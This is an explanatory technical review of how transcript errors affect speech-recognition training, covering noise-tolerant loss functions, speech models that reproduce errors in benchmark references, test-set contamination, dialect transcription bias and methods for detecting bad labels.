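Keren and colleagues tested this at Meta on 10,000 hours of English videos that Facebook users had shared publicly. A program repeated, removed or replaced 10 to 40% of the words, choosing the kind of error at random. For comparison, the team also trained models with one weight for each whole clip, a common way to reduce the influence of bad data.

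| Words with an error | Ordinary loss | One weight per clip | One weight per token | Lost accuracy recovered by token weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.22% | – | – | – |
| 10% | 27.26% | 25.89% | 23.27% | 99% |
| 20% | 31.88% | 29.07% | 25.22% | 77% |
| 30% | 35.00% | 31.73% | 27.06% | 67% |
| 40% | 42.11% | 35.13% | 30.11% | 64% |

The column for the ordinary loss is further evidence that a large amount of training data doesn't cancel out the harm from transcript errors. Even with 10,000 hours of data, a transcript error rate of 10% raised the WER by 17% in relative terms.

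The token weights came from a model trained on another 10,000 hours of the same kind of video. Few teams with bad transcripts also have such a model, so the recovery figures are probably optimistic. A second experiment needed only 100 labelled hours, from LibriSpeech. The team trained a model on them, had it transcribe the other 860 hours, and trained a new model on all 960. They repeated this for five rounds, with each new model labelling the data for the next. The final WER on the harder test set was 16.22% with the ordinary loss, 14.58% with a weight per clip and 10.06% with a weight per token. A model trained on correct transcripts of all 960 hours had a WER of 6.14%.

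### Letting the model skip parts of the transcript

Other training methods need no second model and instead add a wildcard, like the star in forced alignment, that lets the model bypass a bad stretch of transcript. They differ in what the wildcard can replace.

*Star Temporal Classification* (Pratap, Hannun and colleagues, 2022) handles missing words by putting a star before, between and after the words of the transcript. Each star can match any number of words, as long as none of them is the next word in the transcript. In the example above, the transcript "send now" becomes "* send * now *". At the middle frame, the model can then output "it" without a penalty for disagreeing with the transcript. The loss falls from 3.2 to about 0.2, and training no longer moves probability from "it" to the blank.

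The star's flexibility causes a problem early in training, because an untrained model can get a low loss with almost any output. Pratap and colleagues found that training failed without a penalty for using the star, even when only 10% of words were missing from the transcripts. They start with a high penalty and lower it as the model improves.

With 40% of the words missing from LibriSpeech's transcripts, an ordinary CTC model had a WER of 48.2% on the clean test set, and a model trained with stars had 4.5%. With 70% missing, the figures were 100% and 6.9%. An ordinary CTC model trained on the star model's transcripts of the training recordings had a WER of 3.9%, compared with 2.7% for a similar model trained on complete transcripts. The first comparison isn't exact, because the ordinary model output letters and the star model output whole words.

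*Bypass Temporal Classification* (Gao, Wiesner and colleagues, 2023) handles substituted and inserted words by placing a wildcard alongside each word in the transcript, so that an alignment path can go through either one. When half of the words in the transcripts of 100 hours of LibriSpeech were substituted, an ordinary CTC model had a WER of 36.1% on the clean test set, and the bypass model had 7.4%. When random words were inserted at half of the positions, ordinary CTC failed to train, and the bypass model had a WER of 5.6%, about the same as with correct transcripts. Neither model could learn when 70% of the words were substituted.

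Omni-temporal classification, the modified CTC that Gao and colleagues used to train on audiobooks cut at fixed lengths, combines the two ideas. In their example, a speaker says "have a nice day" but the transcript reads "a very good day". The best path becomes "* a * * day", with stars for the missing "have", the extra "very" and the wrong "good".

Their star has the average probability of all the words instead of the sum. Suppose the transcript in the earlier example were "send bit now". At the middle frame, "bit" has a probability of 0.01% and the average word has about 0.19%, so the star is the likelier path before any penalty. If the transcript has the correct "it", which has a probability of 90%, the star is much less likely than the word.

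### Noise-tolerant transducers since 2025

Wildcards are harder to add to a transducer because its next output depends on the text so far, and a skipped word leaves that text uncertain. The weakly supervised transducer (WST) that Gao, Liao and colleagues developed gets around this by making each output depend only on the most recent token. Its wildcards can replace a token of the transcript, or a blank where the transcript lacks a word. The table gives WERs on LibriSpeech's clean test set after training with 50% errors:

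| Errors in the transcripts | Ordinary CTC | Omni-temporal | Ordinary transducer | WST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Missing | 57.7% | 17.6% | failed | 15.8% |
| Substituted | 47.7% | 15.4% | 29.4% | 10.4% |
| Inserted | 72.8% | 7.9% | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| All three kinds | failed | 13.1% | 27.1% | 10.2% |

Letting the model skip words in the transcript works almost perfectly for inserted words, because the correct text is still there. Missing words still harm the model, because a wildcard keeps it from learning something false but can't supply the missing word.

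Bataev developed similar loss functions for an ordinary transducer, without restricting how much earlier text it uses. Letting the model skip frames recovered 94% of the accuracy lost when half of the words were missing. Letting it skip words recovered 61% of the accuracy lost to 50% insertions, and allowing both recovered 47% of the accuracy lost to 50% substitutions. Bataev also built a more realistic mixture, in which half of the utterances were correct and the other half had all three kinds of error. On this mixture, the combined method lowered the WER on the harder test set from 9.5% to 7.0%, compared with 6.0% for a model trained on correct transcripts.

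WST's gains are smaller on errors that occur naturally. Gao, Liao and colleagues also trained on 10,000 hours of recordings collected online. About 10% of the words were still wrong after cleaning, based on a hand check of 400 utterances. On test recordings in a range of English accents, the ordinary transducer had a WER of 22.65% and WST had 21.71%, a relative improvement of 4%. WST was better for five of the six accent groups and practically equal for the other. Nobody has correct transcripts for the 10,000 hours, so it isn't clear how much of the harm from the errors WST removed.

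Inaccurate transcripts can also serve as a first stage of training. *From Weak Labels to Strong Results* (2025) describes a speech recogniser for school classrooms that was trained first on 5,000 hours of audio with imprecise transcripts and then on a small set with accurate ones. It outperformed earlier methods that had only limited classroom data. The first stage exposes the model to the voices and noise of real classrooms, and the second can correct errors such as leaving out words.

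## Models that learn a corpus's errors as rules

In most of the simulations above, the errors fell at random. When errors are systematic, a model can learn when to expect them.

Suppose a recogniser trains on several corpora in which speakers say "thank you". A fifth of these phrases come from European Parliament recordings, whose transcripts omit 90% of them. The other corpora's transcripts keep them all, so 18% are missing overall. If the model treats every clip alike, it does best by predicting an omission with 18% probability each time, and its average loss is 0.47 per phrase. If it can recognise a Parliament recording by its sound, it can predict an omission with 90% probability there and 0% elsewhere, and its average loss falls to 0.07. The model can therefore lower its loss by learning which corpus a clip comes from.

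If the test references have the same omissions, this rule also lowers the word error rate (WER). Take a test set with 1,000 reference words, of which 30 are wrong, so that a perfect transcriber has a WER of 3%. The table compares two imperfect models, with invented figures:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard words where the reference is right | 29 | 32 |
| Wrong reference words reproduced | 0 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
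| WER against the reference | (29 + 30) / 1,000 = 5.9% | (32 + 22) / 1,000 = 5.4% |
| WER against what the speakers said | 29 / 1,000 = 2.9% | (32 + 8) / 1,000 = 4.0% |

Model B has the better score, although it makes over a third more errors.

VoxPopuli's English test set is close to this example. Lebryk and colleagues at the voice AI company Hume found that the six models with the lowest WERs reproduced up to 30% of its wrong references. Reproducing 30% of them lowers the WER by about 0.9 points. Models with WERs of 6.5% or higher reproduced few errors, and the best score is 1.1 points below that level, so copied errors could explain much of the gap. Artificial Analysis corrected the references for part of this test set in its benchmark *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), which lowered models' WER by 3.5 points on average. This supports the estimate that about 3% of the reference words are wrong.

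### Which errors the models reproduced

Lebryk and colleagues checked the references with four recognisers, chosen because their output closely matched the sounds in the recordings. The recognisers flagged 1,113 errors in 745 clips. In 586 cases the reference had a different word from the one spoken, in 441 it was missing a word, and in 86 it had an extra one.

Some of these errors are hard to explain as mishearing. In one clip, the speaker mentions more than "one thousand six hundred" amendments, but the reference transcript has "more than 1 amendments". Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird report in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that four of the 11 models also wrote "1" or "one".

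Four of the 11 models were also on the panel, so the team scored each of them on the errors that the other three flagged. This may still favour them, because the team chose them for following the sound. But Whisper, which wasn't on the panel, had the lowest rate, at 2%. The same six models also reproduced more of the errors that people marked by hand, 38 to 52% against 7 to 19% for the other five.

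### Changing the audio around an error

A model might reproduce a wrong reference because the words are unclear. To test this, the team cut each clip down to the error and its neighbouring words. In another test, they kept the whole clip and added eight seconds of ordinary conversation at the end. They also tested the models on their European Parliament recordings from June 2026, which date from after all the models' training. The table gives the share of reference errors that each model reproduced:

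| Model | Original clips | Only the words around the error | Conversation added | June 2026 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 13% | 6% | 12% |
| NVIDIA Canary-Qwen | 23% | 12% | 5% | 15% |
| IBM Granite Speech | 21% | 12% | 20% | 12% |
| Boson AI Higgs Audio | 21% | 12% | 3% | 17% |
| Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | 19% | 9% | 5% | 19% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet | 18% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
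| Qwen3-ASR | 9% | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Moonshine | 6% | 7% | 4% | 10% |
| Mistral Voxtral | 4% | 5% | 3% | 13% |
| Moonshot Kimi-Audio | 3% | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 5% | 2% | 7% |

The first six models reproduced far fewer errors when given only the audio of the affected words, so they can usually transcribe those words correctly. Something in the rest of the clip makes them write the reference's version instead. Adding conversation to the end of the clip also reduced these errors for all of them except Granite, even though it left the original recording intact.

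On average, the first six models reproduced 17 points more errors than the other five on VoxPopuli, but only 4 points more on the June 2026 recordings. The gap narrowed partly because most of the other five reproduced more errors on the new recordings than on VoxPopuli. Some of those apparent errors are probably places where the panel was wrong and the reference was right.

The team also had a speech synthesiser read the corrected sentences in different voices. The reference for one clip omits the opening "thank you", and six of the 11 models left out the phrase on the original recording. Five did so with a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice, and only Phi-4 did with a copy of the voice of someone who spoke in the Parliament in June 2026. With a generic synthetic voice, all 11 models wrote the full phrase. Across the whole set of errors, models reproduced the errors about as often with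 copies of voices from the test set as with the original recordings, but many did so less often with generic voices.

Adding VoxPopuli audio can make models reproduce the errors again. The team took sentences in the copied voices of the June 2026 speakers and added eight seconds of a real VoxPopuli recording. Compared with adding ordinary conversation, this raised the share of reproduced errors by 10 percentage points for Phi-4, 9 for Canary-Qwen, 7 for Higgs and Cohere, and 4 for Parakeet. With generic voices, it raised the share by less than 2 points for Phi-4 and Cohere and had no clear effect on the other models.

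The models seem to rely on different features of the sound. Moderate background noise, which hardly affects overall accuracy, cut Canary-Qwen's rate from 22% to 3% and Parakeet's from 17% to 4%, but left Cohere's at 29%.

### Silenced numbers

In a second kind of test, the team silenced a spoken number wherever it occurred in a clip and checked whether the models wrote it anyway. They chose numbers because the rest of a sentence rarely reveals them. They located the numbers with Meta's CTC aligner, which tends to mark words as starting too late and ending too early, so they widened each silence by 120 milliseconds.

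On LibriSpeech, models wrote the missing number in up to about 40% of cases. On VoxPopuli, Cohere did so in 27% of cases, Higgs in 15% and Canary-Qwen in 14%. When the team kept only the two thirds of numbers that were hardest to guess from the text, these rates rose to 36%, 23% and 24%. If the models had been guessing from the wording, the rates should have fallen.

The team also measured how much the remaining sound helps a model find the number:

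lift = [log P(number | clip with the number silenced) − log P(number | silent clip)] / characters in the number

On the real recordings, Cohere's average lift was 1.52 per character. At that value, the sound of the rest of the clip makes a four-digit year about 440 times as likely as it would be with no sound. On the same sentences in a generic voice, the lift was 0.54, which makes the year about nine times as likely.

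A positive lift can be legitimate, because the words after the gap may narrow down the number. But those words are the same in both voices, so they can't explain the drop. The quality of the synthetic speech can't explain it either, since Whisper's lift rose from 0.70 on the real recordings to 1.01 with the generic voice.

### Spellings that sound the same

The third test uses words that can be spelled two ways but sound the same. VoxPopuli's references always use "Mr", while LibriSpeech's use "Mister". Within LibriSpeech, some references have "any one" and others "anyone". For each pair, the team calculated how often a model matched the reference when it used each spelling, and took the lower of the two rates as the score. A model that always writes "Mr" scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores about 50%.

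Six of the 11 models scored clearly above 50% on "Mr" and "Mister", and eight did on "any one" and "anyone". Some reached about 90%.

Learning the first pair doesn't improve a model's score on the Open ASR Leaderboard, because text normalisation turns "Mr" into "mister" before scoring. The models therefore probably learned it from their training transcripts, not from any effort to raise that score. Normalisation leaves "any one" unchanged, so matching that spelling does lower the WER. However, the models might infer the old-fashioned spelling from the wording of an old novel, so this pair is weaker evidence that they recognise individual recordings by their sound.

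The three tests don't single out the same models. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) describes Hume's first version of the tests, which led to the same conclusion. A developer who runs only one of the tests could miss the problem.

### Switching the behaviour off inside a model

Lebryk and colleagues also looked for the behaviour in the models' encoders, which turn sound into lists of numbers called activations. They took 22 Parliament recordings from June 2026 and made two versions of each, one followed by five seconds of VoxPopuli and the other by five seconds of an audiobook. They averaged the activations over the original part of each recording and subtracted one version from the other. The difference is a direction in the activations that marks nearby VoxPopuli audio.

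Removing this direction from a single layer cut Cohere's share of reproduced errors from 30% to 4%, Canary-Qwen's from 23% to 2% and Parakeet's from 18% to 1%. Granite's fell only from 21% to 14%, Phi-4's didn't change, and Higgs produced garbled text. Adding the direction while the models transcribed a generic voice had a smaller effect, raising Canary-Qwen's share from 1% to 11% and Cohere's from 2% to 7%. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

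Removing the direction raised the WER against VoxPopuli's own references but lowered it by 25 to 40% against references with the panel's corrections. The team measured this reduction on clips in which the panel had found at least one error, so its size depends partly on that selection, but the models did become more accurate on those clips.

Models often still encode the words they omit from transcripts. Phi-4 and Granite never transcribed the opening "thank you" in a set of VoxPopuli clips, but when prompted to translate the same audio into Spanish, Phi-4 included it in 61% of cases and Granite in 39%.

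### Possible causes

The study tested finished models, so it can't show how they came to behave this way. Lebryk and colleagues name several possibilities: the mixture of training data, leaks from the test sets, memorisation, and developers choosing model versions by benchmark score. In the example with models A and B, a developer comparing them on the public test set would release B.

The simplest explanation for the missing "thank you" is ordinary training on VoxPopuli's training set, which has the same omission. The amount of other training data may also matter. Most of the models with high rates trained on less than a million hours of speech, while Qwen3-ASR trained on 40 million. VoxPopuli's roughly 500 hours of transcribed English would be at least 0.05% of the training data for those models and about 0.001% for Qwen3-ASR. But a rule learned from the training set should also apply to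 new Parliament recordings, and the effect was weaker on those for most of the six models. A rule about omissions also can't explain how a model could output a particular number that was silenced in the audio.

VoxPopuli was built with different speakers in its training and test sets, but in the copy on Hugging Face, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training set. The six models with high rates of reproducing errors reproduced 22% of the errors for those speakers and 26% for the others. This rules out familiar voices as the main cause, but some models may still have trained on test clips.

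Models that include a language model may also have seen the test sentences as text. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (Akeret, 2026) cites a finding that two thirds of LibriSpeech's evaluation sentences appear in common language-model training data. But having seen the text can't by itself explain why changing the voice makes a difference.

### Training on the test set in Swiss German

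Akeret tested directly how much a model gains from contact with a test set. The test set has 5,750 recordings of Swiss German speech, which the model had to turn into Standard German text. Swiss German has no standard spelling, so the references are in Standard German, and a sentence often has several correct versions. To make corpora like this one, researchers showed people Standard German sentences and asked them to say them in their own dialect.

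Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 25.68% on 200 of these recordings. Akeret then trained it on the whole test set, including those 200, and on no other Swiss German data. Its WER fell to 13.88%. The best published system on this test set has a WER of 17.5%, and its documentation lists the test set among its training data.

Akeret also trained Whisper on 1,367 hours of Swiss broadcasts, parliamentary debates and online videos, without the test set. This lowered the WER on all 5,750 recordings from 28.56% to 25.60%. After that model was also trained on the test set, its WER on the 200 recordings was 20.91%, higher than the 13.88% of the model trained without the broadcast data. Other models with earlier Swiss German training had WERs of 16.5% to 18.0%.

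Akeret concludes that the test set mainly measures whether a model matches the references' conventions. There is good evidence that conventions matter. A program that sorted the broadcast-trained model's remaining errors attributed 11.3 of the model's 25.6 points of error to acceptable wording, such as "hat gemacht" where the reference has "machte", two past-tense forms of the same verb. Broadcast subtitles also differ in style from sentences written for reading aloud, so a model trained on subtitles has other patterns to unlearn.

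However, the 13.88% doesn't show how much comes from conventions, because the model had trained on the recordings it was scored on and could have memorised their sentences. Training on one half of the test set and scoring on the other would have separated the effect of conventions from that of memorisation. Whisper may also have already learned some Swiss German. Akeret cites a report that an earlier version writes a Swiss subtitling company's credit when it processes the title music of Swiss television programmes.

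A model with no deliberate training in the dialect beat one trained on 1,367 hours of it by more than 11 points. This result shows that a low word error rate on a public test set is weak evidence of skill unless the developer can rule out having trained the model on that set.

### Private test sets and a measure of copying

Srivastav and colleagues, who run the Open ASR Leaderboard, acknowledge that they can't guarantee that models haven't trained on the test sets. They rely partly on using several test sets, so that an unusually good score on one stands out, and partly on including some whose licences forbid commercial use.

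The Open ASR Leaderboard's staff added private recordings in May 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). Two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI, supplied about 30 hours of read and conversational English in 11 sets, with Australian, British, Canadian, Indian and American accents. Developers submit their models, and the staff run them on the private recordings. The leaderboard publishes averages, such as one for all conversational speech, but no scores for individual sets, so that developers can't tune a model to one supplier or accent. The staff added two more accents in November, according to Bezzam's *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026).

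The default ranking still uses only the public sets, and users have to switch on the private ones to see how the order changes. Hugging Face says it is cautious because both suppliers also sell speech data to developers. It asked them not to sell these recordings, but a model trained on similar material from the same supplier could still have an advantage. To limit that advantage, Hugging Face weights the two suppliers equally in the private average. Artificial Analysis gives its private set more influence. Its 469 recordings of people reading prompts for voice assistants make up half of each model's score.

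Private recordings make it harder for models to learn a test set's errors, but they also prevent outsiders from checking the references. For the public sets, the leaderboard has also added a "Benchmark fitting" tab, which shows the share of VoxPopuli's reference errors each model reproduces and how closely its spellings follow each dataset's references. Users can therefore see when a model with a low WER also copies many reference errors.

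Lebryk and colleagues also recommend splitting a corpus into training and test sets by date or by speaker rather than at random. Their results suggest that date matters more, since new speakers from the same VoxPopuli corpus made no difference but recordings from 2026 did.

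## Which speakers the errors fall on

A recogniser can do badly on a group of speakers because its training corpus has few recordings of them, or because their transcripts are worse. Collecting more recordings helps with the first problem but not the second, because the same transcribers will make the same errors on the new speech. In Amazon's simulation, going from 5,000 to 80,000 hours of speech hardly changed the harm done by words missing from the transcripts. The second problem calls for better transcripts, for instance from transcribers who know the dialect.

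If a filter discards most of a group's clips, the corpus looks as if they were never collected, and any new recordings would go through the same filter. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review, treats data collection and annotation as separate steps, either of which can disadvantage these speakers. The best evidence on how well people transcribe a dialect is for African American English, which has its own consistent rules of grammar and pronunciation.

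### Court reporters in Philadelphia

Court reporters take down testimony word for word, and their text becomes the official record. They must be certified as 95% or 98% accurate, depending on the certifying organisation, but the test doesn't cover dialects. In *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019), 27 reporters, a third of Philadelphia's official pool, transcribed African American English.

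Jones and Kalbfeld describe the procedure in a blog post also called *Testifying While Black*. Nine native speakers from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City each read 83 sentences taken from real speech. The sentences covered 13 features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" or "are" ("he a delivery man") and using "be" for habits ("he don't be in that neighborhood"). The reporters heard a warning tone, then the sentence twice, then ten seconds of silence. They wrote down what they heard and paraphrased it in "classroom English". The reporters said the audio was clearer than in court and that they had plenty of time.

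On average, the reporters got 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the sentences right. In 31% of the transcriptions, the errors changed who did something, what they did, when or where. The reporters paraphrased only 33% of the sentences correctly.

The errors seem to cluster in certain sentences. If they were spread evenly, only 39% of five-word sentences would be entirely correct, but the reporters got 59.5% of sentences entirely right. They got almost every word of some sentences wrong, transcribing "He don't eat meat" as "He's bindling me" and "He a delivery man" as "he's Larry, man".

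Other errors produce sentences that read normally. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) gives the example "That cop partner been got transferred", where a stressed "been" means that the transfer happened a long time ago. A reporter wrote "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred." Only one word in six is wrong, but the error adds a person's name and removes the information about when the transfer happened. The reporters may not have noticed such errors. According to *Testifying while black* (2019), a press release from the Linguistic Society of America, speakers of mainstream American English are often unaware that they have misunderstood the dialect.

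The study didn't include mainstream American English for comparison, so the size of the gap between dialects is unknown. The researchers chose sentences for their dialect grammar and played them without context. Reporters would probably also score below 95% on isolated sentences in their own dialect, though perhaps not by much. Black reporters, about seven of the 27, didn't transcribe significantly better than the others, but with a group that small, the study could only have detected a large difference.

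Court reporters seldom write training data for speech recognisers, but other transcribers untrained in the dialect are likely to make similar errors. Some of these would be systematic, such as hearing every stressed "been" as "Ben", which would teach a model the same wrong word each time.

### Aligners on unfamiliar speech

The Montreal Forced Aligner's (MFA's) average phone-boundary error was under 15 milliseconds in benchmarks that, as McAuliffe and colleagues acknowledge, used adult speakers of well-represented dialects. Their comparison has no figures for children, less common dialects or second-language speakers.

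MFA's English model trained on speech from the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria, and on some second-language speech. MFA's coverage of other languages is thinner. It has separate pronunciation dictionaries for dialects of only five languages. For 17 others, its developers don't know which dialect the pronunciations represent, but think most come from standard varieties.

Indirect evidence suggests that unfamiliar speech makes alignment worse. MFA can adapt its model to new recordings by shifting its estimate of how each phone sounds. Adapting the English models to young Scottish children changed them more than adapting them to adult men with a General American accent, so the children's speech was further from the models' original estimates. A more extreme test aligned Korean speech with the English model, mapping Korean sounds to English ones. The average phone-boundary error was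 21.8 milliseconds, against 14.8 for MFA's Korean model, and adaptation lowered it to 15.9. Adapting the Korean model to the same speech made almost no difference.

A dictionary can also cause more errors for one dialect than another. Many English speakers drop the last consonant of words such as "west" and "cold", and speakers of African American English often do. If the dictionary lists only the full form of "west", MFA still assigns the missing "t" the minimum duration of 30 milliseconds, twice the average error in the benchmarks.

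Adding the short forms to the dictionary solves this only if the aligner can tell which form the speaker used. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) added them and trained MFA on the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a collection of interviews. They compared MFA's choices with those of two people on 2,714 words. MFA's choice matched one person's on 64.0% of the words and the other's on 41.1%, while the two people agreed with each other on only 60.3%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people scored 0.18. They may have disagreed so often because a consonant can be partly pronounced.

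Part of L2-ARCTIC, a benchmark for second-language speech, has boundaries that are supposed to be hand-marked but seem to come from an aligner, so testing against them measures agreement with that aligner.

### Whose clips a filter discards

Most corpora keep a clip only if a recogniser's output is close enough to the transcript. Suppose a corpus has 900 hours from group A and 100 hours from group B, all in ten-word clips with perfect transcripts. The recogniser gets 5% of group A's words wrong and 15% of group B's, and its errors fall at random. The chance that a clip has no errors is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, for group A and 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%, for group B. The table gives the results for three cut-offs:

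| Highest WER allowed | Group A clips kept | Group B clips kept | Group B's share of the remaining corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (two errors) | 98.8% | 82.0% | 8.4% |
| 10% (one error) | 91.4% | 54.4% | 6.2% |
| 0% (exact match) | 59.9% | 19.7% | 3.5% |

Group B made up 10% of the corpus before filtering. The filter removed only clips with perfect transcripts, so it did not improve label quality. For clips this short, GigaSpeech's 4% limit requires an exact match. At that limit, a developer would have to record five hours of group B speech to add one hour to the corpus. The clips that survive are also the ones the recogniser already handles well, so they may under-represent the features that make group B hard to recognise. In real data, errors cluster in difficult clips, so more clips would match exactly than in this example, but the gap between the groups would remain.

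The closest real measurement comes from *Transcribing Children's Speech*, which tests a filter on recordings of Dutch children reading aloud. The filter keeps a clip only if the recogniser's output matches the text the child was asked to read. The JASMIN corpus has children aged 7 to 11 recorded in quiet conditions. The DART corpus has children aged 8 and 9 who are still learning to read, recorded with varying microphones and background noise. With the best single recogniser, the filter kept 640 of JASMIN's 720 correctly read clips (88.9%), but only 421 of DART's 1,280 (32.9%). With Whisper before any further training, it kept 59.5% of JASMIN's and 19.0% of DART's.

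The children's age and reading skill are only one possible reason for this difference. DART is noisier and consists mostly of single words, which give a recogniser no context. The best recogniser had also been trained on other JASMIN recordings, possibly from some of the same children. Removing the DART clips that had noise markers or that annotators disagreed on raised the share kept to only 36.6%.

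The filter worked as intended, since over 98% of the clips it kept were read correctly. But it also discards every clip in which the recogniser correctly transcribes a child's mistake, because the transcript doesn't match the prompt. Over half of the clips in JASMIN contain a reading error. A recogniser trained only on the remaining clips would have almost no examples of misread words, which a reading tutor needs to detect.

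Accepting a clip if any of three recognisers matched the text raised the share kept to 94.3% in JASMIN and 44.4% in DART, but the kept clips had slightly more errors. The National Library of Sweden's team also warned about dialects when it filtered Swedish speech with Whisper.

Filters on written text matter too, because many recognisers include a language model. Mojarad and Tang cite a study that found that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in open text collections, and that common quality filters remove it more often than they remove mainstream American English.

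### Invented text and long pauses

Whisper sometimes writes sentences when nobody is speaking, and this affects some people more than others. People with aphasia, a language disorder usually caused by a stroke, often pause for a long time while they search for a word. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on over 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes speech from people with aphasia. According to Zolkepli's summary of the study, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of those transcripts, 38% contained harmful text, such as text that described violence, invented associations or implied false authority. The rate of invented text was higher for speakers with longer pauses.

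Experiments with added noise support the idea that the pauses themselves matter. Barański and colleagues found that Whisper was more likely to output words nobody said when the non-speech sound added to a spoken clip was longer. Noise played over the speech raised the rate of these errors only slightly more than noise placed next to it.

A different model can avoid some of these errors. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) presents a version of Whisper for verbatim transcription and tests it on the AphasiaBank recordings from Koenecke and colleagues' study. The model produced no harmful invented text, but it repeated itself in loops on 10 recordings. The team removed these loops by deleting any word shorter than 50 milliseconds. If the test used only recordings on which Whisper had failed, almost any other model would look better, and the result would be weak evidence about what new errors the model makes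 on other recordings.

One clip in a hundred is a small share of a training corpus, but if developers use Whisper's transcripts as training labels, the labels for people who pause for a long time will contain more of the invented sentences. A strict hallucination filter would then remove more of these speakers' clips. Cutting out the pauses before transcription avoids both problems, but a model trained on the shortened audio gets no examples of long pauses in the middle of a sentence.

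### Do worse transcripts explain worse recognition?

Gaps in recognition between accents are well documented. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English. In each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 points between Southern British and Irish English to 26 points between mainstream US English and Vietnamese-accented English. The typical gap is smaller, because they chose the accent with the most errors in each set.

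The gap shrank significantly over time on only two of the eight sets. On one of those, which includes the Irish speakers, it grew again with the latest models. Errors on some accents also rose sharply from one model to the next. On one set of sentences read with the accent of Nkore, a Ugandan language, Meta's MMS model had a word error rate 65 points higher than the model before it. Most developers wouldn't have noticed, since only 12 of the 61 benchmark tests in the models' own reports used data chosen for its variety of accents.

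These figures don't show the cause. The amount of training speech is an obvious candidate, and Metzger and colleagues note that only 29 of VoxPopuli's 1,800 transcribed hours are accented English. But in a study of Irish by Lonergan and colleagues, cited by Mojarad and Tang, a recogniser trained on equal shares of each dialect still did better on some dialects than on others. Worse transcripts for some dialects could explain that result, but so could dialects that vary more between speakers or differ more from the standard spelling.

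Training on more speech of the usual kind doesn't seem to help either. Mojarad and Tang tested five recognisers on 10,036 stretches of CORAAL interviews. The WER was 9.7 to 13.6 points higher where the speaker left out "is" or "are" than where the speaker said it. Two of the recognisers differed mainly in how much of GigaSpeech they had trained on, and the gap was 9.7 points with 250 hours and 13.6 with 2,500. The larger training set lowered the overall WER by only about a point. The recordings where speakers left out the word also differ from the others in when and where they were made, so some of the gap may come from the audio.

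Scoring conventions account for part of such gaps. CORAAL's transcribers left out words that the speaker left out, so a recogniser that writes "they are almost alike" for "They almost alike" makes one error against three words, a WER of 33%. They used standard spelling for dropped consonants, so a recogniser that writes "tes" when a speaker drops the final consonant of "test" is also marked wrong. An early look at the output suggested that wav2vec 2.0 often did this. Scores for people who stutter also depend on the convention, because the reference transcript may record their speech verbatim or only the words they intended.

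Differences in wording can't fully explain why error rates differ between groups of speakers. In a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, five commercial recognisers had about twice the WER for Black speakers as for white speakers, and the gap was as large when both groups said identical phrases. The researchers attributed the gap to the part of the recognisers that processes sound.

The simulations with deliberate errors give a rough idea of how much bad transcripts could contribute. When a program put errors into 20% of the words in the training transcripts, WER rose by about 3 points on LibriSpeech's harder test set and by 9 points on Facebook videos. The court reporters got 17% of the words wrong. If a group's training transcripts were that bad and the simulated effect carried over, the increase in WER could be as large as the smallest gap that Metzger and colleagues measured, but well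 short of the largest. This estimate could be too low, because the simulated errors were random and a model can learn systematic errors as rules. It could also be too high, because a model trained on several groups may learn the right words from the other groups' transcripts.

A direct test would have to vary both the amount of speech and the quality of the transcripts, and compare groups of speakers. The studies with evidence on at least one of these differ in what they cover:

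| Study | Amount of speech | Transcript quality | Compares groups of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzger and colleagues | differs between models | not measured | yes |
| Mojarad and Tang | two amounts, for one pair of models | not measured | no, compares features of one dialect |
| Lonergan and colleagues | equal for each dialect | not measured | yes |
| Jones and colleagues | no model trained | measured | no |
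| Amazon's simulation | varied | varied | no |
| Jiang and colleagues | held constant | original or corrected | no, one group only |

*Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (2025) varies the number of speakers, the hours of speech and the mix of accents in the training data, but not the accuracy of the transcripts.

Jiang and colleagues' study of speakers with Down syndrome came closest to testing label quality for a group that recognisers transcribe poorly. But fewer than 5% of those speakers' utterances needed a different word, while the court reporters made at least one error in 40% of the sentences they transcribed.

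## Finding and repairing bad labels

Developers who suspect errors in a corpus usually have too many hours of speech to listen to all of it, so they use programs to score every clip and then listen to the ones with the worst scores. Every scoring method misses some kinds of error and flags some clips that are fine.

### Checks that need no recogniser

The easiest checks use only the text and the audio file. Bakhturina and colleagues list every character in a corpus, because unexpected ones point to bad text normalisation. Normalised English needs 28 characters, counting the space and the apostrophe, but the transcripts of the approved English clips in Common Voice had 149 different characters.

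They also divided the length of each transcript by the length of its clip. In English, 30 or more characters a second, twice the normal pace, suggests that the text includes words nobody said. Some approved Common Voice clips had up to 127 characters a second. To find clips that break off in the middle of a word, they measured how loud the sound was at the very end, when it has usually faded in a well-cut clip.

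None of these checks detects a wrong word, or a transcript that belongs to another clip of about the same length.

### Alignment confidence

An aligner's confidence score can reveal a clip with the wrong text, but seldom a single wrong word in a long clip.

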